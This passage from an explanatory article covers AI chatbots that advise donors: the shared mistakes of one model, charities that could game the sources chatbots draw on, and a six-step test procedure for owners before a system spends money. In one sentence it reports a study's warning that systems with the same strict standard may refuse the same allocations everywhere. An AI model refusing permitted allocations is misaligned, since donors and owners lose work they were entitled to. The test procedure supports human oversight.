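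Donors who rely on one model also share its mistakes. If 100 independent advisers each have a one in five chance of recommending a bad charity, about 20 will do so, and the other 80 may raise doubts. If all 100 use the same model, there is an 80% chance that none makes the mistake and a 20% chance that they all do. The average loss is the same, but when the model is wrong, no adviser makes a different choice that could expose the error.

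A second chatbot may not provide an independent opinion. Eight of the ten configurations in the May test ranked global health first, and in Zhao and colleagues' cases the choice among the 11 models made almost no difference. Han and colleagues warn that systems with the same strict standard may refuse the same allocations everywhere, a problem that researchers call algorithmic monoculture. None of these studies measured how many donors follow a chatbot's advice, so they don't show how much money the advice affects.

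Shared sources make the problem worse. In the January exercise, ChatGPT based much of one answer on a single website of doubtful quality. A charity that learned to write pages that chatbots pick up could gain thousands of donors without doing any more good.

A developer could give the model up-to-date figures on how much more money each charity can use, and have it divide its recommendations accordingly. In the example, it would send one donor in four to A. The model could also recommend a pooled fund, whose managers can see how much money has arrived and direct it to charities that can still use it. This would prevent overfunding but make more donors depend on one evaluator's estimates.

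### A short test procedure

An owner could run these tests before giving a system any money:

1. Decide about 50 realistic cases, with costs and benefits, before looking at the system's choices. Include some in which the owner would turn down the most cost-effective option.
2. Reword each case without changing the facts, and run every version ten times. The versions should ask the system to advise and to spend, to act for a committee and for a single donor, and to reason at length and in one sentence. Some should name the person in need, since that also changed some models' answers in Raiyan's study. Count how often the choice changes.
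3. Raise the price of the chosen option until the system switches to another, then check whether that break-even falls within the range the owner has set.
4. Give the same cases to random choice, equal shares and a spreadsheet formula. If the formula does better by the owner's own measure, use the formula.
5. Check the facts by hand. If staff check 300 randomly chosen citations and find none invented, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. For a system that ranks people, visit a random sample of households, including some that never applied, and count how many eligible ones it missed.
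6. Hide 20 deliberate mistakes among 400 files and count how many the reviewers catch. Then submit a complaint, and time how long staff take to stop a payment and reverse a decision.

A system that passes can start with a small budget. The owner should repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model or anyone changes its instructions.
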